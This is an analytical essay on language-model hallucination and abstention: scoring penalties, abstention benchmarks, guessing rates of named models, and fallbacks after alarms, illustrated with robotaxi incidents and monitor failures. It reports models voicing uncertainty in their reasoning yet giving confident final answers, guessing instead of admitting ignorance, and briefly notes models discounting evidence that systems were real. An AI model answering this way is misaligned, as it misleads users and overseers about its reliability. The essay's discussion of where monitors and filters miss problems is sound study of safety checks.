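*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring models encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even an answer with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but under its rubric "I don't know" might still score lower than an answer with made-up facts.

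"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes giving one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for an error, where t is the confidence above which a model should answer. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) This scoring is equivalent to Chow's rule. At the 75% threshold, abstaining loses one point compared with a correct answer and an error loses four, so a model should abstain when its chance of error is above 25%.

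Kalai and colleagues also want each question's instructions to state the threshold, t. A model that isn't told the penalty has to guess how cautiously to answer. Stating it lets one model do well at every threshold by answering more questions when t is low and fewer when t is high. Testers can check whether a model does this by asking it the same questions with several values of t.

The paper's argument about incentives is convincing, but the paper includes no experiment in which a model trained with different scoring guesses less. One of its examples helps show why novelty detection can't catch all guesses. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A question about a birthday is familiar, but the model lacks the fact and can't work it out from anything else it has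 learned. The paper lists OOD prompts as only one of several causes of error.

Another approach is to train a model to state its confidence along with its answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) contrasts the usual right-or-wrong reward with proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score for an honest probability. One such rule is the log-loss, which is −log q for a right answer given with confidence q and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. If a model is right 60% of the time, its average loss is 0.67 when it states 60% and 0.98 when it states 90%. Stating a confidence also separates the estimate from the decision to abstain, so a developer could apply Chow's rule to the same model with different penalties for a medical service and a quiz game.

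### Do language models abstain when they should?

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine dose. The researchers made some of these by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems. A response counted as abstention if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. A small language model classified the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

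Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models for step-by-step reasoning made them worse at it, lowering the share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained by 24% on average. This also happened in mathematics and science, which such training covers. Letting the s1 model reason for longer made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

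Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one model, Tülu 3, at successive stages of its training. Abstention mostly improved when the model learned from example responses and human preferences, although not on questions with missing information. It worsened when the model was rewarded for answers that a program could check. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, since rewarding correct final answers doesn't reward the model for noticing that a question has no answer.

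Reasoning models often seem to detect a bad question and answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found models expressing uncertainty in their reasoning before giving confident final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that these models can tell internally whether a problem is solvable but don't say when it isn't. A system prompt that describes when to abstain increased abstention without causing many more needless refusals. These results suggest that part of the problem is the threshold for abstaining, which is easier to change than the model's ability to recognize a bad question.

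Newer models have the same weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with the ordinary versions they were built from. The ordinary versions did better at abstaining than at answering, though this result came from four of the six pairs. The reasoning models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

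*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models that control robots from images and instructions, using 6,069 image-instruction pairs. The models abstained on 41.3% of instructions about an object that wasn't there, but on only 2.6% of ambiguous ones, such as an instruction to pick up "the cup" when there are two. More reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models abstain less.

Developers can train models directly to abstain. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to give "I don't know" as its final answer in a fixed format, so a program can count abstentions without a judge. Its test on AbstentionBench uses 8,220 prompts, 44.7% of them unanswerable. The test is useful for comparing models, but a model that abstains on about 45% of prompts may be far too cautious for ordinary users, whose questions mostly have answers.

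All these tests differ from a test of novelty because many unanswerable questions look ordinary. For example, removing one number from a school mathematics problem can make it unanswerable, but the text still closely resembles the training data.

### Guessing rates in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, scores models somewhat as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave models 6,000 difficult factual questions without access to search and told them to answer only if confident. A correct answer earns one point, an error loses one, and an abstention or a partly correct answer earns nothing. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score when its confidence is above 50%, though the prompt doesn't state that threshold. In the first results, the best model scored 4.8 out of 100, and a model that always abstained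 would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 36.

Scores have risen a lot since then, even though Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a top score of 54. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. This is in effect how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

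In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Gemini models ran at high reasoning effort and the others at maximum effort.

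A model with a guessing rate of 50% can still be right in most of its answers. Claude Opus 5.5's score and guessing rate imply that, out of every 100 questions, it got about 65 right and 17 wrong, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 18. About 79% of its full answers were therefore correct. For Argon, with 48 right and about two wrong, the figure is 96%.

Which model is best depends on how heavily errors are penalized. The column for a penalty of 1 shows the published scores. The other columns are estimates from the rounded rates, in points per 100 questions.

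| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first when errors carry no penalty, but it ranks last, with a score far below zero, when each error loses nine points. Going from Argon to Carbon adds ten correct answers and two or three wrong ones, which raises the score at a penalty of 3 and lowers it at a penalty of 9. At a penalty of 99, which corresponds to a 1% limit on the chance of error, even Argon would score much worse than a model that never answered.

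The comparison may be unfair to the models that guess more, because no one told them about these penalties, and they might abstain more often if someone did. The guessing rate also doesn't show whether Argon can tell which of its answers are wrong or has a strict threshold and declines many questions it would have got right. Running the same model at several stated thresholds would help separate these explanations.

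### Fixed or context-dependent thresholds

Because errors cost more in some uses than in others, Chow's rule implies that one threshold can't be right everywhere. Sharma, Tapas and Patra (2026), in *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection*, adjust theirs for each prompt:

τ = τ_base + α·sensitivity(c) − β·trust(u)

Here c is the subject of the prompt, u is the user's history, and α and β set how much each matters. The threshold starts at 0.80 and rises to 0.95 for medical questions or falls to 0.70 for creative writing. Sharma and colleagues report far fewer false positives with this system, especially in those two areas.

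The evidence for adjusting thresholds in this way is limited. The test prompts were partly synthetic, and the users' histories were simulated. The system also combines five detectors, so the improvement may come from better detection. It is also unclear whether a higher threshold is stricter. Sharma and colleagues call 0.95 stricter, which makes sense if a response needs a high score to pass. But their safety score appears to add up signs of toxicity, in which case a higher threshold would let more through.

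Adjusting the threshold for abstaining by subject is reasonable in principle, since a mistake about a drug dose usually does more harm than a weak line in a poem. But the system has to identify the subject correctly, and it is most likely to fail at that on novel prompts. Someone could also present a medical question as part of a short story to get the more lenient threshold.

Adjusting for trust is harder to justify. A good history may show that a user is unlikely to misuse an answer, but it doesn't make the answer more likely to be right. A doctor who has never misused the model can still ask about a drug that it has never encountered.

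Fixed thresholds are easier to test than ones that vary with context. Every additional context needs its own tuning data, and a threshold that varies continuously with each user's history is almost impossible to check thoroughly. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harms ideal but impractical, because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. For most systems, a few thresholds are probably best, each fixed in advance for a known use such as a medical service and tested on data from that use. The developer of such a service already knows the context and doesn't need to infer it from each prompt.

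Varying the threshold doesn't help when errors and correct answers get similar scores. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, blocked a model's answer when this score was above 0.55:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

A is the agreement among three answers to the same question, P is how little the answer changes when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied documents. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, each received 50 questions, including ten that were answerable and ten whose documents contradicted each other. Responses to all the answerable questions passed the threshold, but so did wrong responses to seven of the ten with contradictory documents, where the models should have abstained. The models had picked one document and repeated its claim consistently, so all three signals were high.

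Instructing the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient prevented all seven of those errors, but it also made each model refuse one of the ten answerable questions.

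## What the system does after it abstains

An alarm only helps if the action it triggers is safer than the prediction it replaces. If a car flags a mattress and brakes hard, the lorry behind may hit the car. A chatbot that flags a strange question about poisoning may refuse to tell a parent what to do. Hodge and colleagues describe an update strategy as part of deploying a model. It sets out the immediate response to an alert, how to assess its impact and how to fix the cause. The penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule is the harm done by that immediate response, and it can change within minutes.

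### What a car can do

The mildest response is to slow down. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second. Slowing to 30 km/h at a gentle 3 m/s² takes about two seconds and 21 metres, and gives the detector more frames of the object before the car reaches it. A false alarm delays the passengers by a few seconds.

Stopping completely at the same gentle rate takes 4.6 seconds and 32 metres. Emergency braking at 7 m/s² takes two seconds and 14 metres, but it is more dangerous for whoever is behind. Where the car stops matters too. Driving standards use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that a car reaches when it can't continue its trip. Reaching it usually means pulling over, which takes longer than braking because the car has to find a free space and may have to change lanes.

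The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the standard should set a minimum for how safe this state must be. A car that pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, has stopped without removing much of the risk. Smith would arguably class such a car as level 3, where a person must still act as the fallback, rather than level 4, where the car handles its own fallback.

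Handing over to a driver takes longer than braking. If the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel, the car travels another 69 metres at 50 km/h, or 181 metres at 130 km/h. A robotaxi has no driver to hand over to, so its operator employs remote agents. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives US companies' figures for how long a signal takes to travel between car and agent. The averages ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds one way, and the worst case was 500. The agent's thinking time adds much more. In a letter to the senator, Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, put the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds". At 50 km/h a car travels 139 metres in ten seconds, so remote advice is too slow for avoiding a collision but suits a car that can safely wait.

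The remote agent can also be wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it incorrect information. Companies say their cars reject unsafe advice, but the senator's office points out that this car did not.

### Preparing a fallback before the alarm

Choosing a safe place to stop in an unfamiliar scene requires some understanding of the scene, and the large models that could provide it are slow. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) built a planner called FORTRESS that does this slow reasoning while the robot is still operating normally.

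The system first uses a model that processes images and text to find places that match a written description, such as "vacant road shoulders" for a car or "empty flat roofs" for a drone, and stores their coordinates. A language model then lists general dangers, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". An embedding model turns these dangers and many descriptions of safe scenes into vectors. For each danger, the system sets a distance threshold so that only a small, chosen share of the safe descriptions fall within it. The system can then flag a combination such as "person on a ladder" as too close to "Worker Injury", even though a person and a ladder may each be safe to approach.

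When a separate runtime monitor raises an alarm, FORTRESS looks for a path that leads to a stored place and avoids every area it has classed as dangerous. If there is no such path, it tries another kind of place.

On a drone, finding landing places took 5.8 seconds, and listing dangers took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the language model. After the alarm, the safety check took 0.011 seconds and path planning took 1.28 seconds. A car at 50 km/h would travel 18 metres in those 1.29 seconds, but 217 metres if it had to wait for the slowest language model.

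Ganai and colleagues also tested the danger check on synthetic descriptions of driving scenes:

| Method | Dangerous scenes flagged | Safe scenes accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS, best embedding model | 83% | 98% | 90% |
| o4-mini, asked on the spot | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-4o, asked on the spot | 100% | 23% | 61% |

FORTRESS has the best average, but it misses 17% of the dangerous scenes, while o4-mini misses 12%. If a missed danger is much worse than a detour, o4-mini might be the better choice when there is time to wait for it. The best embedding model also changed with the setting. OpenAI's model scored 90% on driving scenes and 66% on data from a legged robot in a room under construction, while Qwen2 scored 78% on the driving scenes and 90% on the robot data. A developer would need labelled examples of danger to know which to use.

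The hardware tests used the drone and the legged robot, not a car. People still have to write the descriptions of suitable places. The places must also be stationary, so Ganai and colleagues leave manoeuvres such as merging into moving traffic to future work. FORTRESS relies on the separate monitor to trigger the fallback, so the stored places don't help if the monitor misses the problem.

### The San Francisco power cut

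On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote agent before it crosses.

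Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a surge of confirmation requests. Agents fell behind, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of an intersection and forced other drivers to swerve around them.

At a hearing in March, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo had fewer cars than that in the city, so the figure probably counts stoppages. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency crews. An ambulance lost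 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation, found a robotaxi blocking them.

The backlog also affected emergency dispatchers who were trying to clear the streets. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

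The cars already had a suitable rule for dark signals, so the main problem was the wait for confirmation rather than a failure to recognize the situation or know what to do. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. A request answered in ten seconds is a safeguard that causes little delay, but when the answer takes ten minutes and the car is blocking an ambulance, asking may be more dangerous than crossing. The threshold for asking should therefore have risen as the queue of requests grew.

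Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional outage, and cars that receive the message don't need to request help with dark signals. It also told the hearing that it had created a triage system for urgent problems. These changes should prevent the same backlog, but the fleet-wide message replaces many separate checks with one shared assumption. During the outage, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where taking turns would be the wrong rule. A car that no longer requests help at such an intersection has to detect the officer on its own.

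The message also covers only one kind of event. In November 2026, several Waymo cars caused traffic jams in San Francisco because they couldn't get through streets flooded by a storm, and the company paused its service again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### One cause, many requests

A simple model shows why a remote team that copes easily on normal days can fail so badly. Suppose 1,000 cars each have a 1% chance of needing help in any minute, and each agent can answer one request a minute. Ten requests then arrive per minute on average. If the cars need help independently, more than 20 requests arrive in less than 0.2% of minutes, so 20 agents seem like enough.

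Suppose a power cut makes 330 of the cars send a request in the same minute. The other 670 cars still send about seven requests a minute, which leaves 13 agents for the backlog. Clearing it takes about 25 minutes, even if none of the 330 cars reaches a second dark signal. One such event a month raises the average only from 10 to 10.01 requests a minute, so someone who plans staffing from the average would miss the problem.

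The same point holds for much weaker links between the cars. If n cars each need help with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the number of requests is:

n·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

With 1,000 cars and no correlation, the standard deviation is about 3.1 requests. A correlation of 0.01 raises it to 10.4, because it applies to each of the almost half a million pairs of cars.

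Delays can also cause more delays. Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have to free particular cars first. That is hard if the system treats every car as a separate case, and poor handling of the queue can make delays longer than the shortage of agents alone would.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars worldwide, or one for every 43. It told Senator Markey in a letter that cars resolve most requests themselves before an agent answers, and that it plans staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage. Those factors predict ordinary demand well, but not the demand caused by a substation fire. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that it monitors how busy its agents are and puts fewer cars into service when necessary. That limits new requests, but cars already stuck still need help.

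Another solution is to give each request a deadline. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that Aurora's driverless trucks must stay safe, for example by pulling off the freeway, if an agent doesn't answer for any reason. Waymo says in a letter released with Interiano's that its cars look for a place to pull over if they lose their connection. A slow answer over a working connection may not trigger that rule. Treating it like a lost connection would help, as long as there is somewhere to pull over and hundreds of cars don't need the same stretch of kerb.

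Cars can also stop together because they share software. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). This kind of failure can happen without an unusual scene, so better novelty detection would not prevent it.

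### What a language system can do

A language model usually has more time than a car, because a user can wait several seconds for an answer. But it has no equivalent to pulling over, which removes most of the danger that the car itself poses. After a refusal, the user still has the original problem.

Refusing does almost no harm to the developer, and little to a user asking a trivia question, but it can be the worst option in an emergency. If a child has eaten an unfamiliar berry, the parent needs advice within minutes, and a detector may well flag the question as unusual. Saying that the system is uncertain and that the parent should call a poison centre immediately is much safer than a bare refusal.

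Asking a clarifying question requires one more message from the user. It works when the user has the missing information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine dose. If the model has never encountered the medicine, knowing the weight won't help. There may also be nobody to answer, for example when a program sends the prompts overnight.

Looking something up adds some delay and expense, but it can supply facts that the training data lacked, such as the documentation for a programming language released last week. The sources may be wrong or contradict each other. In Hintsanen's small test, contradictory documents led the models to give confident wrong answers.

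The system can also send the prompt to another model. Suppose the usual model costs one unit per prompt and a stronger one costs ten. Sending 10% of prompts to the stronger model raises the average cost from one unit to two. If an unfamiliar topic becomes popular and the share rises to 50%, the average cost rises to six. The stronger model is useful only if it can handle prompts the usual model gets wrong, and models trained on similar data may share the same gaps. A developer should measure the stronger model's accuracy on flagged prompts, since its average on all prompts may be misleading.

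Having people review flagged prompts takes a lot of staff time, even with a fairly good detector. In the earlier example of a million prompts, a detector with a 2% false-alarm rate raised 20,930 alarms, 950 of them real. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 700 hours, or 87 eight-hour shifts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the total to about eight shifts. A Waymo agent can answer within seconds partly because the question is narrow, such as whether to cross an intersection. A reviewer who has to read a long conversation and check a medical claim will need far more than two minutes, and the user may have left by then.

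Language systems can also face many alarms with one cause. Suppose that after a major earthquake, 10% of a chatbot's million prompts are about the quake, which its training data don't cover, and the detector flags them all. The usual false alarms on the other prompts bring the total to about 119,000, or roughly 500 shifts of review. Adding reviewers that quickly is unrealistic. But many of the prompts will ask nearly the same thing, so the developer could group them, have one person check an answer, and use it for the whole group. Like Waymo's message to its fleet, a shared answer spreads any mistake to everyone who receives it.

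Simultaneous refusals do less damage than cars stopping simultaneously in one respect, because a stalled conversation doesn't physically block the next one. The harm from 1,000 refusals is therefore roughly 1,000 times the harm from one. But when prompts go to human review, each extra prompt in the queue makes the others wait longer, including the urgent ones.

### Stopping an agent midway

Stopping is riskier when a language model works as an agent and takes actions such as editing files or making payments. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and deletes each old record before it writes the new one. If a monitor halts the agent between those two steps, the record is lost. Letting the agent write the new record first could be safer than stopping it immediately, even if the monitor correctly detected something unusual.

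The agent's developer can prepare for this as FORTRESS does, by planning the fallback before an alarm occurs. The agent can copy every record and check the copies before deleting any originals. It can also save its state at regular points so that it can return to the last safe state after an alarm. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so the best time to run the detector and ask for approval is just before them. Asking before every harmless step too would fill the reviewers' queue and delay the requests that matter.

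### Discarding training examples

No user is waiting during training, so a developer can simply drop a flagged example. But this can preserve the weakness that caused the flag. Suppose 200 of 10,000 comparisons collected for a reward model are in French, and a detector discards 90% of them as unfamiliar. The reward model then learns from only 20 French comparisons and will probably remain unreliable in French. Paying people who read French to check the 180 flagged comparisons would cost more at first, but it would give the reward model the examples it most lacks.

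If flagged responses are dropped while training the policy, it gets no reward or penalty for them, so it has less direct incentive to evade the detector than if each alarm lowered its reward. But it also learns nothing from those responses, including that some were bad. As with a penalty, bad responses that the detector misses can still become more common.

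## Failures that raise no alarm

A planned fallback doesn't help when no monitor flags the error. Official filings on driving failures at Tesla, Waymo and Uber suggest different reasons why a warning may come too late or not at all. None mentions an OOD detector, so they are evidence about warnings in general, not about how well OOD scores work.

### Tesla: a monitor with the same blind spot

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers and brakes, but a driver must supervise it. When Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system" to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. This system is a runtime monitor for covariate shift caused by conditions such as glare, fog or dust.

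The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating the system in October 2024 and upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026. Sriram and Shepardson of Reuters say this step is required before NHTSA can seek a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes of this kind, in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

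NHTSA has not published how the detector works. But FSD relies only on cameras, so the detector presumably has to assess the cameras from their own images. Low sun can turn part of an image into a bright patch with few edges. The driving network detects no car in the patch, and a monitor that uses the same patch may have little evidence that the network missed one.

An alert just before impact is almost as bad as no alert, because a driver may need several seconds to take over. A benchmark that scores each frame separately would still count that alert as a correct detection.

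Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a weak result, since those three crashes might still have happened and the other six presumably would have. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated version and is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

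On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) which visibility conditions the system can't recognise, and how long it takes to detect the others and alert the driver. NHTSA also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Answers were due by 12 August. News coverage up to early December 2026 reported neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

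### Waymo: familiar objects in an unfamiliar arrangement

In June 2026, Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 robotaxis because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In April, six cars in Phoenix had driven past signs closing a ramp. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the problem to the cars wrongly putting avoiding other freeway hazards first, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

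The report does not state whether the cars recognised the individual cones. Even if they did, they could have missed what the cones meant together. Suppose cones appear in 20,000 of a million training frames, and the car is moving at freeway speed in 300,000. If the two were unrelated, about 6,000 frames would show both. If only 12 do, because cars rarely drive through roadworks at speed, the combination is 500 times rarer than it would be by chance. A detector that scores the cones and the speed separately would not flag it.

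The other stated cause has even less to do with novelty detection. A car could recognise both the construction zone and another hazard, then steer into the zone because its software ranks the other hazard as worse. Flagging unfamiliar inputs wouldn't correct that ranking.

Waymo's fix improved recognition of construction zones, changed their priority, and made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

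The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The second recall covers 4,488 vehicles. According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo had updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes on 6 November, three days before the last incidents. Wilkins attributes the stated cause, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, but the article's link leads to the NHTSA recall report. It is unclear how far the November failures had the same causes as the earlier ones. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November one also covers the sixth.

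Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country while it worked on a fix. A company that can't tell which freeway trips will go wrong can abstain from all of them without needing a detector.

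Waymo's other November recall also involves things common on city streets, namely an officer, hand signals and a blocked view. A car followed the officer's directions at an intersection, something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. The car had to act correctly on an instruction when it could no longer see the person who gave it.

### Uber: an alarm held back

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed how the car's software had classified her:

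| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
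| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever its label for her changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road.

"Other" meant an unknown object, so the system had a "none of these" option, which an ordinary softmax classifier lacks. The system applied that label 5.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 100 metres away. But it treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The unstable labels alone were a good reason to slow down. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 74 metres away, and braking gently at 3 m/s² would have stopped it in 67 metres.

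Uber's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for one second. The company had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard, or the human operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, as the system planned a gradual slowdown. The system's design did not allow hard braking just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

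The car hit her at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, it would have hit her at about 17 mph without the delay if the brakes had immediately reached the system's limit of 7 m/s², 1.2 seconds before impact. But the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have been going about 35 mph. The delay therefore probably did less damage than the four seconds of changing labels before it.

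The operator, who was the main safeguard, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. According to phone records, a television programme was streaming on her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. People who supervise automation tend to stop paying attention, and the NTSB also criticised Uber for doing too little about this.

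Designers can also weaken a warning without delaying it. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and what testing Tesla did on drivers' ability to notice the alert. It has also asked about any changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and how they affected missed detections. Any developer who adjusts a threshold should be able to answer these questions, though they aren't evidence that Tesla accepted more missed hazards in return for fewer false alarms.

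### The same causes in language models

A language model that judges its own certainty has the same problem that Tesla's detector appears to have. If the model learned a false date during training, that error can cause both the wrong answer and the high confidence in it. Reward models built from the same pretrained model can share errors for a similar reason.

Asking the model the same question several times exposes guesses, such as DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday, but not mistakes it repeats consistently. If a model gives the same wrong date 95% of the time, three attempts will all give that date 86% of the time. A correct date given equally often would pass the check at the same rate.

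Ordinary words can also describe a new situation, much as ordinary cones can mark a closed lane. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete its old test records, but a colleague has recently started storing real orders under the same label. The wording is familiar, and the agent may have handled many such requests. In incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, models whose instructions described a simulation discounted evidence that the systems were real. A detector that scores only the prompt can't find such a mismatch, because that requires comparing the instructions with what the agent finds as it works.

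Needless refusals annoy users, so the developer of a language model may raise the threshold for an alarm or require several flags before the system responds. The reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested sometimes expressed uncertainty while working and then gave a confident final answer. This resembles the "other" label in Tempe, because in both cases the system had a sign of trouble but didn't act on it.

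Filters that score each message separately also ignore earlier messages. Suppose each message is twice as likely to occur in an unfamiliar kind of conversation as in a familiar one, and the filter raises an alarm at a ratio of ten. Five such messages give a combined ratio of 32 if they are independent evidence, but a filter that scores each one separately never gets above two. Keeping a running score would help, although small errors in the score can add up over a long conversation.

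### What makes a check independent

Suppose a model and its check each fail on a share p of cases, and their failures have a correlation of ρ. The share of cases on which both fail is:

p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

If each of the two fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 cases. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to about once in 900, and a correlation of 0.5 to about once in 200. Making the two less alike can therefore help more than making either one slightly more accurate.

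A second kind of sensor reduces the correlation because different physical conditions impair it. In Tempe, the radar, which does not need street lighting, detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, while she becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before. The extra sensors still did not prevent the crash, because the software that combined their data and predicted her path failed.

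The test car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which used separate software to decide when to brake. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, since the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The Volvo system was off during the crash, as it always was when Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. These problems were evidently solvable, since after the crash Uber made Volvo's braking available while its own software was driving.

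More sensors would do less for a car that detects every cone but doesn't recognize that the lane is closed. Outside information, such as a current list of planned closures, could help. Waymo's June remedy included operational changes to better identify planned construction zones. But such a list is useful only if it is kept up to date, and it can't include an emergency closure that started five minutes ago.

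A prompt has no second physical signal to measure, so a developer needs another independent check, such as asking a second model. Even models from different companies may have learned the same false claim from the same web pages, and so make the same mistake. Comparing answers catches more errors when a question has many possible wrong answers. Two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong will always agree, but if they both get a birthday wrong, they will often give different dates.

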